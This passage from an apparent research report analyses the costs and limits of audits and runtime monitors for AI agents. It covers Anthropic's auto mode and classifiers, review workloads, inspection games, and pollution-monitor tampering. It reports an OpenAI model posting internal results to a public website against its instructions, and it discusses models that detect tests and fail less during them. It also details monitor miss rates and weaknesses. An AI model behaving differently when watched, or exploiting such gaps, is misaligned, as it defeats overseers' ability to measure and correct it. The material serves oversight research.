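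One method reverses the change that training made to a model and exaggerates the reversal until failures become common, then extrapolates back to the real model. With about 1,000 graded runs, it could estimate failure rates down to around one in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference value. That is precise enough for many decisions about checking, since a company's estimate of the external failure cost may be wrong by a factor of ten. But the method needs the probability of every possible next word from the model both before and after the training, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't get.

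Another approach is to extrapolate from a few requests to many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, fit a curve to the ten riskiest, and predict how risky the worst request in a much larger set would be. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

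These forecasts assume that customers will send the same kinds of requests as the auditors did. This assumption matters because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues need only ordinary access to a model and as few as 200 evaluations, but their prompts are artificial, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment. For most companies that deploy agents, targeted tests are therefore the most practical option.

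### What only an audit can examine

Auditors can stage a dangerous situation before it occurs in live traffic, where a monitor could examine it only afterwards. For example, they might send a payments agent a forged email asking it to change a supplier's bank details, using a copy of the system where no money moves. If the agent complies, the company can fix the fault before it loses any money. But the audit can miss the fault if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently.

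A cheap test can also underestimate what an agent can do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many software benchmarks limit spending on the model to about $1 to $10 a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising such limits changes the measured capability. An auditor who wants to know whether criminals could misuse an agent should therefore spend at least as much on each attempt as a determined criminal would.

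Audits can also look beyond the agent's behaviour. Vadlamani and colleagues list training data and training pipelines among the things a developer's own teams can audit, while outside researchers can usually only send requests and read the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors of the leading developers much deeper access, and gives cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

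| Type of outside audit | Estimated cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few weeks to a few months, mainly testing one system | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice |
| Several months, with internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
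| Continuous access to the whole company | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring |

Auditing a whole company is useful because a developer may have many versions of a model, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. A correct audit of the public version can still miss the greatest danger. Interviews can also reveal a habit of cutting corners before it causes a failure that a monitor could catch. A company that runs a customer service agent on a rented model would probably not pay these prices for its own audit, but it depends on audits like these for anything it can't see inside the model.

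Auditors also have more time to reach a judgment. An automated monitor may have a second or two to judge a reply, while a doctor can spend an afternoon deciding whether medical advice was dangerous. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors read the code and experimental records, then question the team for up to about 90 minutes. The team gets short notice so that it can't study what it should already know. If nobody can explain an important part of the work, the company has to hold back every release that depends on that part until somebody can explain it.

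## What a runtime monitor costs and what it catches

A runtime monitor examines every task, so it may catch rare failures that an audit would almost certainly miss. In early 2025, the computing for the monitor could add about a quarter to the cost of running a model. That cost has since fallen so far that a company may now spend more on the people who review the monitor's alerts than on the computing.

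### One action through a monitor

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor called auto mode. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same program. The agent finds some on the company's shared server and prepares a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens next.

The system first applies fixed rules, which let the agent read files and edit those in its own project without further checks, because these actions rarely do lasting harm. These rules don't cover a deletion on a shared server, so it goes to the monitor, a second language model. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't get a dangerous command approved.

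The monitor first gives a one-word verdict, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this stage. If the verdict is to block, the monitor examines the same material again and reasons at length before giving a final answer. Here it would block the deletion, because the request was vague and the command can't be undone. The agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

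Other monitors score an answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. After each token, or fragment of a word, the monitor estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

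A monitor can also pass a question to another model or a decision to the user. When a check on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a biology question, a less capable model answers it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work alone for hours or days. The monitor reads the whole session, since steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to something the user would never approve. It can then pause the agent and ask the user whether to continue.

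The right threshold for blocking an output depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a false alarm costs F and an escaped defect costs L, blocking is cheaper whenever the probability of a defect is above F/(F + L). If a false alarm costs $1 and an escaped defect costs $50,000, the company should block any output with more than a 0.002% chance of being defective. This will block many sound outputs, but it is still the cheaper policy if the monitor's probabilities are accurate.

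According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, knowing that this would frustrate people with ordinary questions about their health. In August 2026 it released a retrained monitor that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Moving the threshold alone would have let through more of the dangerous requests, so the company had to make the monitor better at distinguishing them from ordinary ones.

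### Alerts that come too late

Auto mode holds each command until the check is finished. If the check ran a minute after the deletion, the branches would already be gone. The alert would still help somebody restore a backup and stop the agent from deleting anything else.

In an example OpenAI gives from its own research, staff told an internal model to post its results in the company's chat, but the model also posted them on a public website where people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record entries cited it.

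Even a delay of a second or two in stopping a flagged answer can matter. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to try to break their system, one report at first appeared to show that an attack had completely succeeded. The monitor had worked, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after it flagged an answer.

Late alerts are more useful when a fault keeps producing defects. Suppose a bad update makes an agent fail 5% of the time. At a million requests a month, the agent handles about 700 in half an hour. If a reviewer reads the first alert within 30 minutes and switches the agent off, about 35 customers get a faulty result. With quarterly audits and no monitor, about 75,000 customers would.

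### How Anthropic made its monitors cheaper

The monitor that Sharma and colleagues tested for everyday use in January 2025 raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of requests refused on Anthropic's public chat service by 0.38 percentage points. For an agent with a million requests a month, that increase would mean 3,800 more refusals. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to get round its safety training with the monitor, compared with 14% without it.

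*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a runtime monitor. The oldest checks questions and answers separately. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its question, which makes it harder to fool but takes more computation. The two-stage version is a cascade in which a small model checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger model. The production version replaces the small model with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text).

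| Version | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the production version with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the oldest version, the reduction is about 29-fold.

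The 23.7% from 2025 is on a different scale because it is a share of the cost of running the protected model. Anthropic estimates that the new system, measured the same way, would add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0. The same monitor adds a smaller percentage when the protected model is more expensive to run.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 points of 2025, but in their own comparison the oldest version refused only 0.073%, and two other versions refused less than the production version. They measured the 0.05% in a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes any justified refusals, so the false alarm rate can't exceed it.

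The evidence that the new system is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. If it were as easy to break as the oldest version, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade costs c₁ + s × c₂ per case, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and s is the share of cases that the first check sends to the second. In Anthropic's version, the small model costs about a third as much as the large one and sends on about 10% of exchanges. If the large model costs 1 per exchange it checks, the average cost per exchange is 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43, and the small model accounts for 77% of that.

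By this arithmetic, the cascade is 2.3 times cheaper than running the large model on everything. The rest of the 5.4-fold saving over the exchange classifier came from a newer large model and more efficient software, which had already reduced the cost about threefold. (Multiplying the two gives almost seven, so the cascade probably saved a little less in practice than these rounded figures imply.)

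To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute. The total could not have fallen below 0.33 even if the small model had passed on no traffic. A probe adds almost no compute because it reuses activations the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate monitor. Their probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

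Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They note that checking everything with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. They relied on their probe when its score was very high or very low and consulted a language model only for scores in between. Together, the two made slightly fewer serious errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The probes had trouble with long inputs unless the researchers redesigned them, and they did little against attackers who adapted to them.

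Even a monitor that does little computation can need extra hardware. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on a large model that occupied four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. With 64 people using the model at once, running the probe on the same four GPUs reduced the model's output by 4.8% and lengthened the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth GPU for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6%. But unless the extra GPU can serve several models, the operator pays for 25% more hardware and output per GPU falls by about a fifth.

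A cascade also tends to miss more than its first stage does, because the second stage wrongly clears some real defects. In auto mode, the quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 real cases, so the whole system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

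The final score in Anthropic's weapons monitor is a weighted average of the probe's score and the larger model's, with slightly more weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate model make less similar mistakes than two separate models do, so combining them catches more.

### False alarms and reviewers' time

Suppose an agent handles a million tasks, ten of which go seriously wrong. Its monitor catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 0.05% of the sound tasks. That produces 8 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so about one alert in 64 is real. If a person spends ten minutes on each alert, reviewing all 508 takes about 85 hours.

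Nearly all of that time depends on the false alarm rate. A monitor that also caught the other two failures would add 20 minutes of work, and small changes in the false alarm rate would affect the total far more.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million tasks | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 7.4% | 18 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.6% | 85 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 0.2% | 668 |
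| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% | 8,335 |

At $50 an hour, 85 hours of review cost about $4,200. If each task uses 10 cents of computing, a monitor that adds 1% to that costs another $1,000, so the reviewers are the main expense. At the 2025 overhead of 23.7%, the monitor's computing would have cost $23,700, far more than the reviewers. Even at 1%, the monitor's computing costs more than the reviewers if each task uses more than about 42 cents of computing, as a long coding job easily can. The company also has fixed costs, which it can spread over its volume as in the factory formula.

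Review and computing together cost about $5,200, or $650 for each of the eight failures, provided the reviewers recognise all eight in time to stop them. That is worth paying if a failure costs $50,000, but not if it costs $100.

A company can avoid much of this work by not sending every alert to a person. In auto mode, a false alarm normally makes the agent retry once. This matters in long sessions, because even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms are independent. With OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents, the user reviews the alert and can let the agent continue. The operator pays no reviewers, but its customers spend time reviewing alerts.

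### How well people review

The example assumes that each alert takes ten minutes to review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) timed people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the last of their three studies, each check took about four minutes, with a soft limit of five. At that speed, reviewing the 508 alerts would take 34 hours. The studies were small, with 12 employees of a large technology firm in each, but they suggest that reviewers miss a lot.

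In the first study, participants worked alongside the agent. One task was to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study tested three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the formats, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

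For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with the old one. Half of the answers participants checked were wrong. With the new interface, participants took 230 seconds instead of 271 to identify a wrong answer, and the share of correct verdicts rose from 73% to 77%. But the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The improvement in verdicts came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected only with the old interface. When participants missed an error, they were also more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

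Thirteen out of 24 is an effectiveness of 0.54, and these participants knew they were looking for errors. People who see mostly harmless cases may do much worse. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Testers stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

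Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The result still fits the behaviour of real users, who approve 97% of such requests. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user did not ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so part of that difference may come from the kind of work they do.

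A reviewer of alerts is in a slightly different position, since a monitor has already flagged the case as suspicious. But if only one alert in 64 is real, the reviewer soon learns to expect false alerts. If reviewers' effectiveness were 0.54, they would recognise about four of the eight true alerts in the example, and the cost per failure stopped would rise from $650 to about $1,200. At 0.136, they would recognise one, and the cost would rise to about $4,800.

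### Letting people skip the safe cases

Reviewers need less time if they can tell which outputs are probably right. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had four language models do six kinds of financial services paperwork, such as extracting fees from fund documents and reconciling accounts. Ahuja then calculated how many of the results a person would have to check, starting with those with the lowest confidence, to keep the remaining errors below 1%.

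If the AI states no confidence, the reviewer has no basis for skipping any results and has to check them all. When Ahuja required the models to cite a source and state their confidence for each result, the share the reviewer had to check fell to 49%. Making the models check their own work as well reduced it to 44%, but the job took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. On documents that Ahuja had not used to set the cut-off, errors stayed within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 cases with stated confidence and in 16 of 20 with self-checking.

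Ahuja concludes that the value of such a system depends less on how often it is right than on how much of its work people still have to check. Even if people check everything, the system can pay for itself when each check takes seconds, as with a single fee in a document, but not when checking takes almost as long as doing the work.

This helps a bank that processes a few hundred documents far more than it helps a company with a million requests a month. The company would need about 200 full-time reviewers to check 49% of its replies at four minutes each. The models' stated confidence also only weakly predicted their errors, and for summaries of long documents it was barely better than chance.

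### Why coverage is not effectiveness

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs that its agents were acting against their users' intentions. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from unusual or local set-ups that the system did not yet cover. The monitor, which was the company's most powerful model at the time, read the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, and serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. Anthropic also runs automated checks on every request to its Fable models.

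These figures describe coverage, the share of work that a monitor examines. A monitor with 99.9% coverage and an effectiveness of 0.3 would still miss about 70% of failures. It is encouraging that OpenAI's monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as other cases. But employees can report only what they notice, so this comparison can't reveal the failures that matter most here, which are those that both the employees and the monitor missed.

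Reviewers can't tell from the alerts alone how many failures the monitor missed. If they confirm eight real failures in a month, the monitor may have missed two others or 72.

Companies therefore test their monitors on failures they already know about, and the measured miss rate depends heavily on which failures they choose. Auto mode missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data, about 7% of artificial attacks from an outside testing firm, 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and 17% of the 52 real cases. Anthropic improved the monitor between some of these tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even the real cases probably leave out the hardest ones, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later.

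The probe that Alfano and colleagues built detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a general-purpose language model, when both were allowed to flag about 5% of harmless sessions. But an AI judge labeled the passages used to train and test the probe, so the 93.1% measures the probe's agreement with that judge, and mistakes they share don't count against the probe.

The company can measure the escape rate only with independent labels for cases that the monitor let through. It has to renew these labels because the monitor's effectiveness can change, for instance when a developer trains a model in a way that weakens the monitor.

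Independent labels can also be wrong. One of Ahuja's answer keys put a client in the wrong regulatory category. Two models got the case right and lost marks for it, while a third made the same mistake as the key and appeared perfect. All of Ahuja's automated checks passed, and the error was found only because the result looked implausible.

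## Firms that know when they will be inspected

The defects discussed so far have been accidents, but a company may also cut corners on purpose. For example, it may switch off a slow safety check to save money, then switch it back on before the auditors arrive. If it doesn't know when they will arrive, the risk of an audit can deter it from cutting corners even in months without one.

### The simplest inspection game

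Suppose a regulator oversees a company that runs AI agents. The company gains g in each period in which it skips required checks. The regulator audits it with probability a. An audit catches a cheating company with probability e, and the company then pays a fine F. On average, cheating brings in g and costs a × e × F, so a company that cares only about money will comply if

a × e × F ≥ g.

If g is $1 million, F is $15 million and e is 0.6, the audit probability has to be at least 1/(0.6 × 15), or 11%. If each period is a quarter, the regulator needs to audit the company about once every two and a quarter years.

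The regulator can leave 89% of periods unchecked because the company doesn't know in advance which ones they will be. In the inspection game, checking the other 11% prevents every deliberate violation, whereas checking 11% of an agent's replies for accidental defects would do nothing about defects in the rest. Fines can't deter a bug that the company doesn't know about, so the company still needs other checks for accidents.

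The required audit rate also depends on how large a fine the regulator can collect. The law may cap fines, or the company may be unable to pay.

| Largest possible fine | Audit probability needed if e = 0.6 | If e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 11% | 7% |
| $5 million | 33% | 22% |
| $2 million | 83% | 56% |
| $1.5 million | No rate is enough | 74% |
| $1 million | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

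If the fine is $1.5 million and e is 0.6, a company that expects an audit every period still pays an average of only $0.9 million in fines for a violation that earns it $1 million. The regulator then has to improve its audits, confiscate the gain on top of the fine, or require a monitor that blocks the violation. The case for continuously monitoring a dishonest company is therefore strongest where fines are small compared with what cheating earns.

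### When the regulator can't commit

All this assumes that the regulator carries out the audits it has threatened. If the threat works, every audit finds nothing, and a regulator that is short of money will be tempted to skip some. A company that expects this will start cheating again.

Suppose an audit costs $300,000 and has a 60% chance of catching a company that is cheating, and the regulator values each catch at $2 million. An audit then pays for itself if the company cheats at least 25% of the time, because 0.25 × 0.6 × $2 million is $300,000. If neither side can commit to a plan, then in the only equilibrium the company cheats in 25% of periods and the regulator audits in 11%. A regulator that could commit to auditing in slightly more than 11% of periods would deter all cheating with almost the same number of audits.

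Game theorists call this advantage leadership. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys a field that began with arms control in the 1960s and shows that an inspector can become the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it.

If the regulator can't commit to an audit rate, larger fines don't reduce cheating. If the fine doubles to $30 million, the regulator audits half as often and the company still cheats 25% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a game between two AI models, one that solves tasks and one that decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, the share of good answers depends on the checker's costs and rewards, and the solver's penalty affects only how often the checker reviews answers.

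Larger fines do help when the inspector commits to audit rates in advance. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study such an inspector, who audits many people who may lie to get a payment. They prove that raising the penalty never leaves the inspector worse off, assuming the penalty is at least as large as the payment. This assumption excludes cases like those at the bottom of the table.

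A regulator can make its promise believable in several ways. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, point to US aviation rules, under which an aircraft can't legally fly without an annual inspection. They also suggest that a regulator overseeing many companies could commit to inspecting a fixed fraction of them each period.

### Random or predictable dates

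In theory, surprise audits are better than announced ones only under certain conditions, one of which is that the regulator can afford enough audits.

Suppose the regulator in the example can audit in only 5% of periods. If it spreads these audits at random, the expected fine is $0.45 million per period, and the company always cheats. If it announces that audits will fall only within a particular 45% of periods, the probability of an audit in each of those periods rises to 11%, and the company complies 45% of the time instead of never. The same reasoning applies to subject matter, so a regulator with very few auditors might announce that it will examine only medical uses of AI.

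*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies this logic to speeding drivers to work out when a school should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover. In Varas and colleagues' summary of the result, monitoring should be predictable if it is very costly and random otherwise. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) similarly finds that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional bursts of intense surveillance. The 45% example works because the company decides separately in each period whether to cheat, and an audit reveals only what the company is doing at the time.

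Varas and colleagues consider a company whose quality changes slowly. Its quality is either high or low, and effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the current quality to the public, and the company's income depends on its reputation. Effort today pays off only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. If T is the time until then, the company makes a full effort as long as the expected value of

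e^(−(r + λ)T)

never falls below k(r + λ)/λ. (The e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, not effectiveness.) Here r is the discount rate, λ is the speed at which quality changes, and k is the cost of effort relative to the income from a perfect reputation.

With r at 10% a year, λ at 1 a year and k at 0.45, the required value is about 0.5. Inspections on fixed dates must then be at most 7.6 months apart. If they come at random, with the same chance every day, the average gap can be as long as 10.9 months. The fixed schedule needs 44% more inspections because the company has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection. If the interval is short enough to motivate the company at that point, it motivates the company more than necessary for the rest of the cycle.

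Fixed dates produce more useful information than random ones. A random inspection may come just after the previous one, when the regulator already knows the company's quality and learns little. Fixed dates are best if the regulator mainly wants to learn about quality, say to steer customers away from bad providers, and the company needs little pressure to behave well. If the regulator cares only about incentives, it should inspect entirely at random.

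If both matter, the best policy can be a mixture. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the company alone for a period. It then inspects some companies immediately and the others at random times. With the numbers above and a four-month break, it would inspect 44% of companies as soon as the break ended, and the average gap between inspections would be about ten months.

These results depend on a regulator that can commit, and on companies that fear for their reputation more than they fear fines. If the regulator can't commit, fixed dates may be better even for incentives. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study a regulator that carries out each inspection only if it finds it worthwhile. In their model, the regulator achieves the most compliance by inspecting at regular intervals and suspending inspections while a company admits to breaking the rules. One likely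 reason is that anybody can see when a regulator has missed a scheduled inspection, but when inspections are random, a missed one can be mistaken for chance.

Unannounced inspections also deter less if the company knows how many to expect. If a regulator makes exactly one unannounced visit a year, the company can break the rules for the rest of the year after that visit without risking another inspection.

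Surprise matters much less if auditors can examine past behavior. An auditor who grades a random sample of a whole quarter's conversations can announce the date months ahead, since the company can't change what its agent has already said. This works only if the company can't edit or delete the logs. A company can prepare much more easily for a test of how its agent behaves on the day of the audit.

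### Air pollution on unwatched days

Direct evidence of how AI companies respond to audit dates is scarce, but economists have studied the same problem in air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure fine particles only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. In the inspection game above, a random check on one day in six would have been enough, because the 17% chance of inspection is higher than the 11% required. A published schedule makes that chance 100% on the monitored day and zero on the other five.

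Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure particle pollution on all six days of each six-day monitoring cycle, at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored one.

Several comparisons suggest that the schedule caused the drop in pollution on monitoring days. Zou found no gap near sites that measured every day, or near sites that followed the six-day schedule for pollutants without a legal limit. When a site closed, the gap near it disappeared, even though the national calendar still showed which days it would have measured. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others, so the cities had been reducing pollution on monitoring days, not moving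 it to other days.

The 1.6% gap is small, but it varied. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual legal standard, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. With a 7% gap, readings from monitored days alone understate average pollution by about 6%, at the time when a county is most likely to break the limit.

Local governments, rather than factories, may be mainly responsible for the lower pollution on monitored days. The EPA penalises whole counties, and local governments know when they are close to the limit. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. The extra warnings make up only about 100 of the 6,232 in the data, so they can explain at most part of the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days.

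At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a response at those far from any daily monitor. According to EPA figures from 1993, measuring every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, roughly twice the $21,000 for one day in six, and produced six times as many readings.

### Tampering with continuous monitors

Continuous measurement can also reveal how wrong earlier reports were. China automated its air pollution monitors on different days in different cities to counter suspected tampering by local officials. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the switch. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, although actual pollution had no reason to change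 abruptly on those dates.

If the automated readings were right, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Differences between instruments could explain some of the jump, but Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer and more polluted cities, a pattern that is hard to explain by instruments alone. People searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the false reports had probably kept some of them from protecting themselves.

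Automation doesn't help if somebody can turn the monitor off. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A nearby pollution monitor in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault, and the monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed.

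Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether an air monitor in one city tended to stop at convenient times, when the city expected bad air. The city issued 21 alerts for such days between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally recorded data on 88% of scheduled days, but the rate fell by 28 percentage points on alert days.

They then tested 1,359 continuous monitors in 167 counties, comparing each monitor's record on alert days with its record on randomly chosen dates. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. The test did not use location, so the clusters suggest a common local cause. A monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious in a county that was already violating air quality rules than elsewhere in the same state.

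This evidence is statistical and doesn't prove intent. EPA staff suggested that agencies might have been servicing the monitors to prepare them for the bad air. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to record.

The rules made this easy because a monitor could typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter, or about 23 days' worth, without consequences. That was more than enough to leave out the worst days. A company that runs its own AI monitor could also switch it off during risky updates if its regulator looked only at the share of traffic covered. The regulator therefore needs to know when the monitor was off and what the agent was doing at the time.

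People can also corrupt whoever runs the monitors. Conference slides discussing *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a study of pollution control in China, describe evidence that new collusive ties formed after a reform and that underreporting followed. The study's results come from a period after China had begun to automate.

### False reports in a simulated audit

A company may let auditors in and still mislead them with the figures it reports. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this for AI regulation. A company reports a score between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. When the auditor audits a round, it learns the true score and flags the report if the gap between the reported and true scores is too large for chance to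 explain.

The company follows one of five strategies. It can report figures from two rounds earlier, always add five percentage points, or report the best of five estimates. It can also add five points while cutting its sample from 1,000 cases to 100, or add five points only in rounds without an audit. The auditor has five policies and does not know which strategy the company is using. The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor flags a report, counting runs with no flag as 12.

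| Company's strategy | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds, announced | Every third round, minimum sample of 500 | Two audits, then every round after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old figures | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Always adds 5 points | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Best of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Adds 5 points, small sample | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
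| Adds 5 points between audits | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The company in the last row escapes because it knows the schedule. Choosing the audit rounds at random doesn't help if the auditor announces them. Burnat and Davidson reran the simulation with a secret random schedule, and the auditor caught the company in all 30 runs. A company that always added five points lasted 1.3 rounds on average. A company that guessed the schedule and reported honestly when it expected an audit lasted 2.1 rounds. It would have had to guess all four audit rounds correctly to escape completely, a chance of one in 495.

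Secrecy doesn't help the auditor catch a company with a small sample. With 1,000 cases and a score near 0.5, the auditor flags any gap above 3.1 points. With 100 cases, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 9.8 points, so a five-point exaggeration passes even if the auditor checks every round. This is equivalent to setting e to zero in the inspection game, where no audit rate or fine is high enough to deter it.

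A minimum sample size solves this problem, but it also flags honest companies that have only a few hundred cases to report. Ordinary audits can also flag honest companies by chance. With four audits, this happens to an honest company at least once in about 17% to 20% of runs. A stricter statistical test reduces this to 6.5% or less, but an auditor who audits every third round then takes 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a company that reports the best of five estimates.

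The simulation uses no data from real companies, and Burnat and Davidson chose some of the numbers to make the strategies work. In the simulation, the company gains nothing by lying and faces no penalty when caught, so the results can't show which strategy a real company would choose or how often companies mislead their auditors. The auditor's task is also unrealistically easy, because an audit reveals the true score exactly, while a real auditor would have to estimate it from a sample.

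## AI systems that behave differently when tested or monitored

A company that wants to cheat an inspector has to find out when the inspector is coming. An AI model may only need to read the test case, because tests often differ from real work in ways it can detect. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested "evaluation awareness." If the model fails less often when it recognizes a test, the audit will show a lower defect rate than customers experience. Runtime monitors avoid this problem because they check real work, but the signal they use can stop reflecting what the model does.

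### A correction for recognised tests

Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test cases, and a share s of its usual failures disappears in those cases. It fails at its normal rate, d, in the cases it doesn't recognise and at d(1 − s) in the ones it does. The audit therefore measures

(1 − a)d + a × d(1 − s) = d(1 − as).

If a model's true defect rate is 2%, but it recognises 90% of audit cases as tests and fails half as often on those, the audit will measure a defect rate of 1.1%.

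| Share of tests recognised (a) | No failures disappear (s = 0) | Half disappear (s = 0.5) | All disappear (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 96% | 2.0% | 1.04% | 0.08% |

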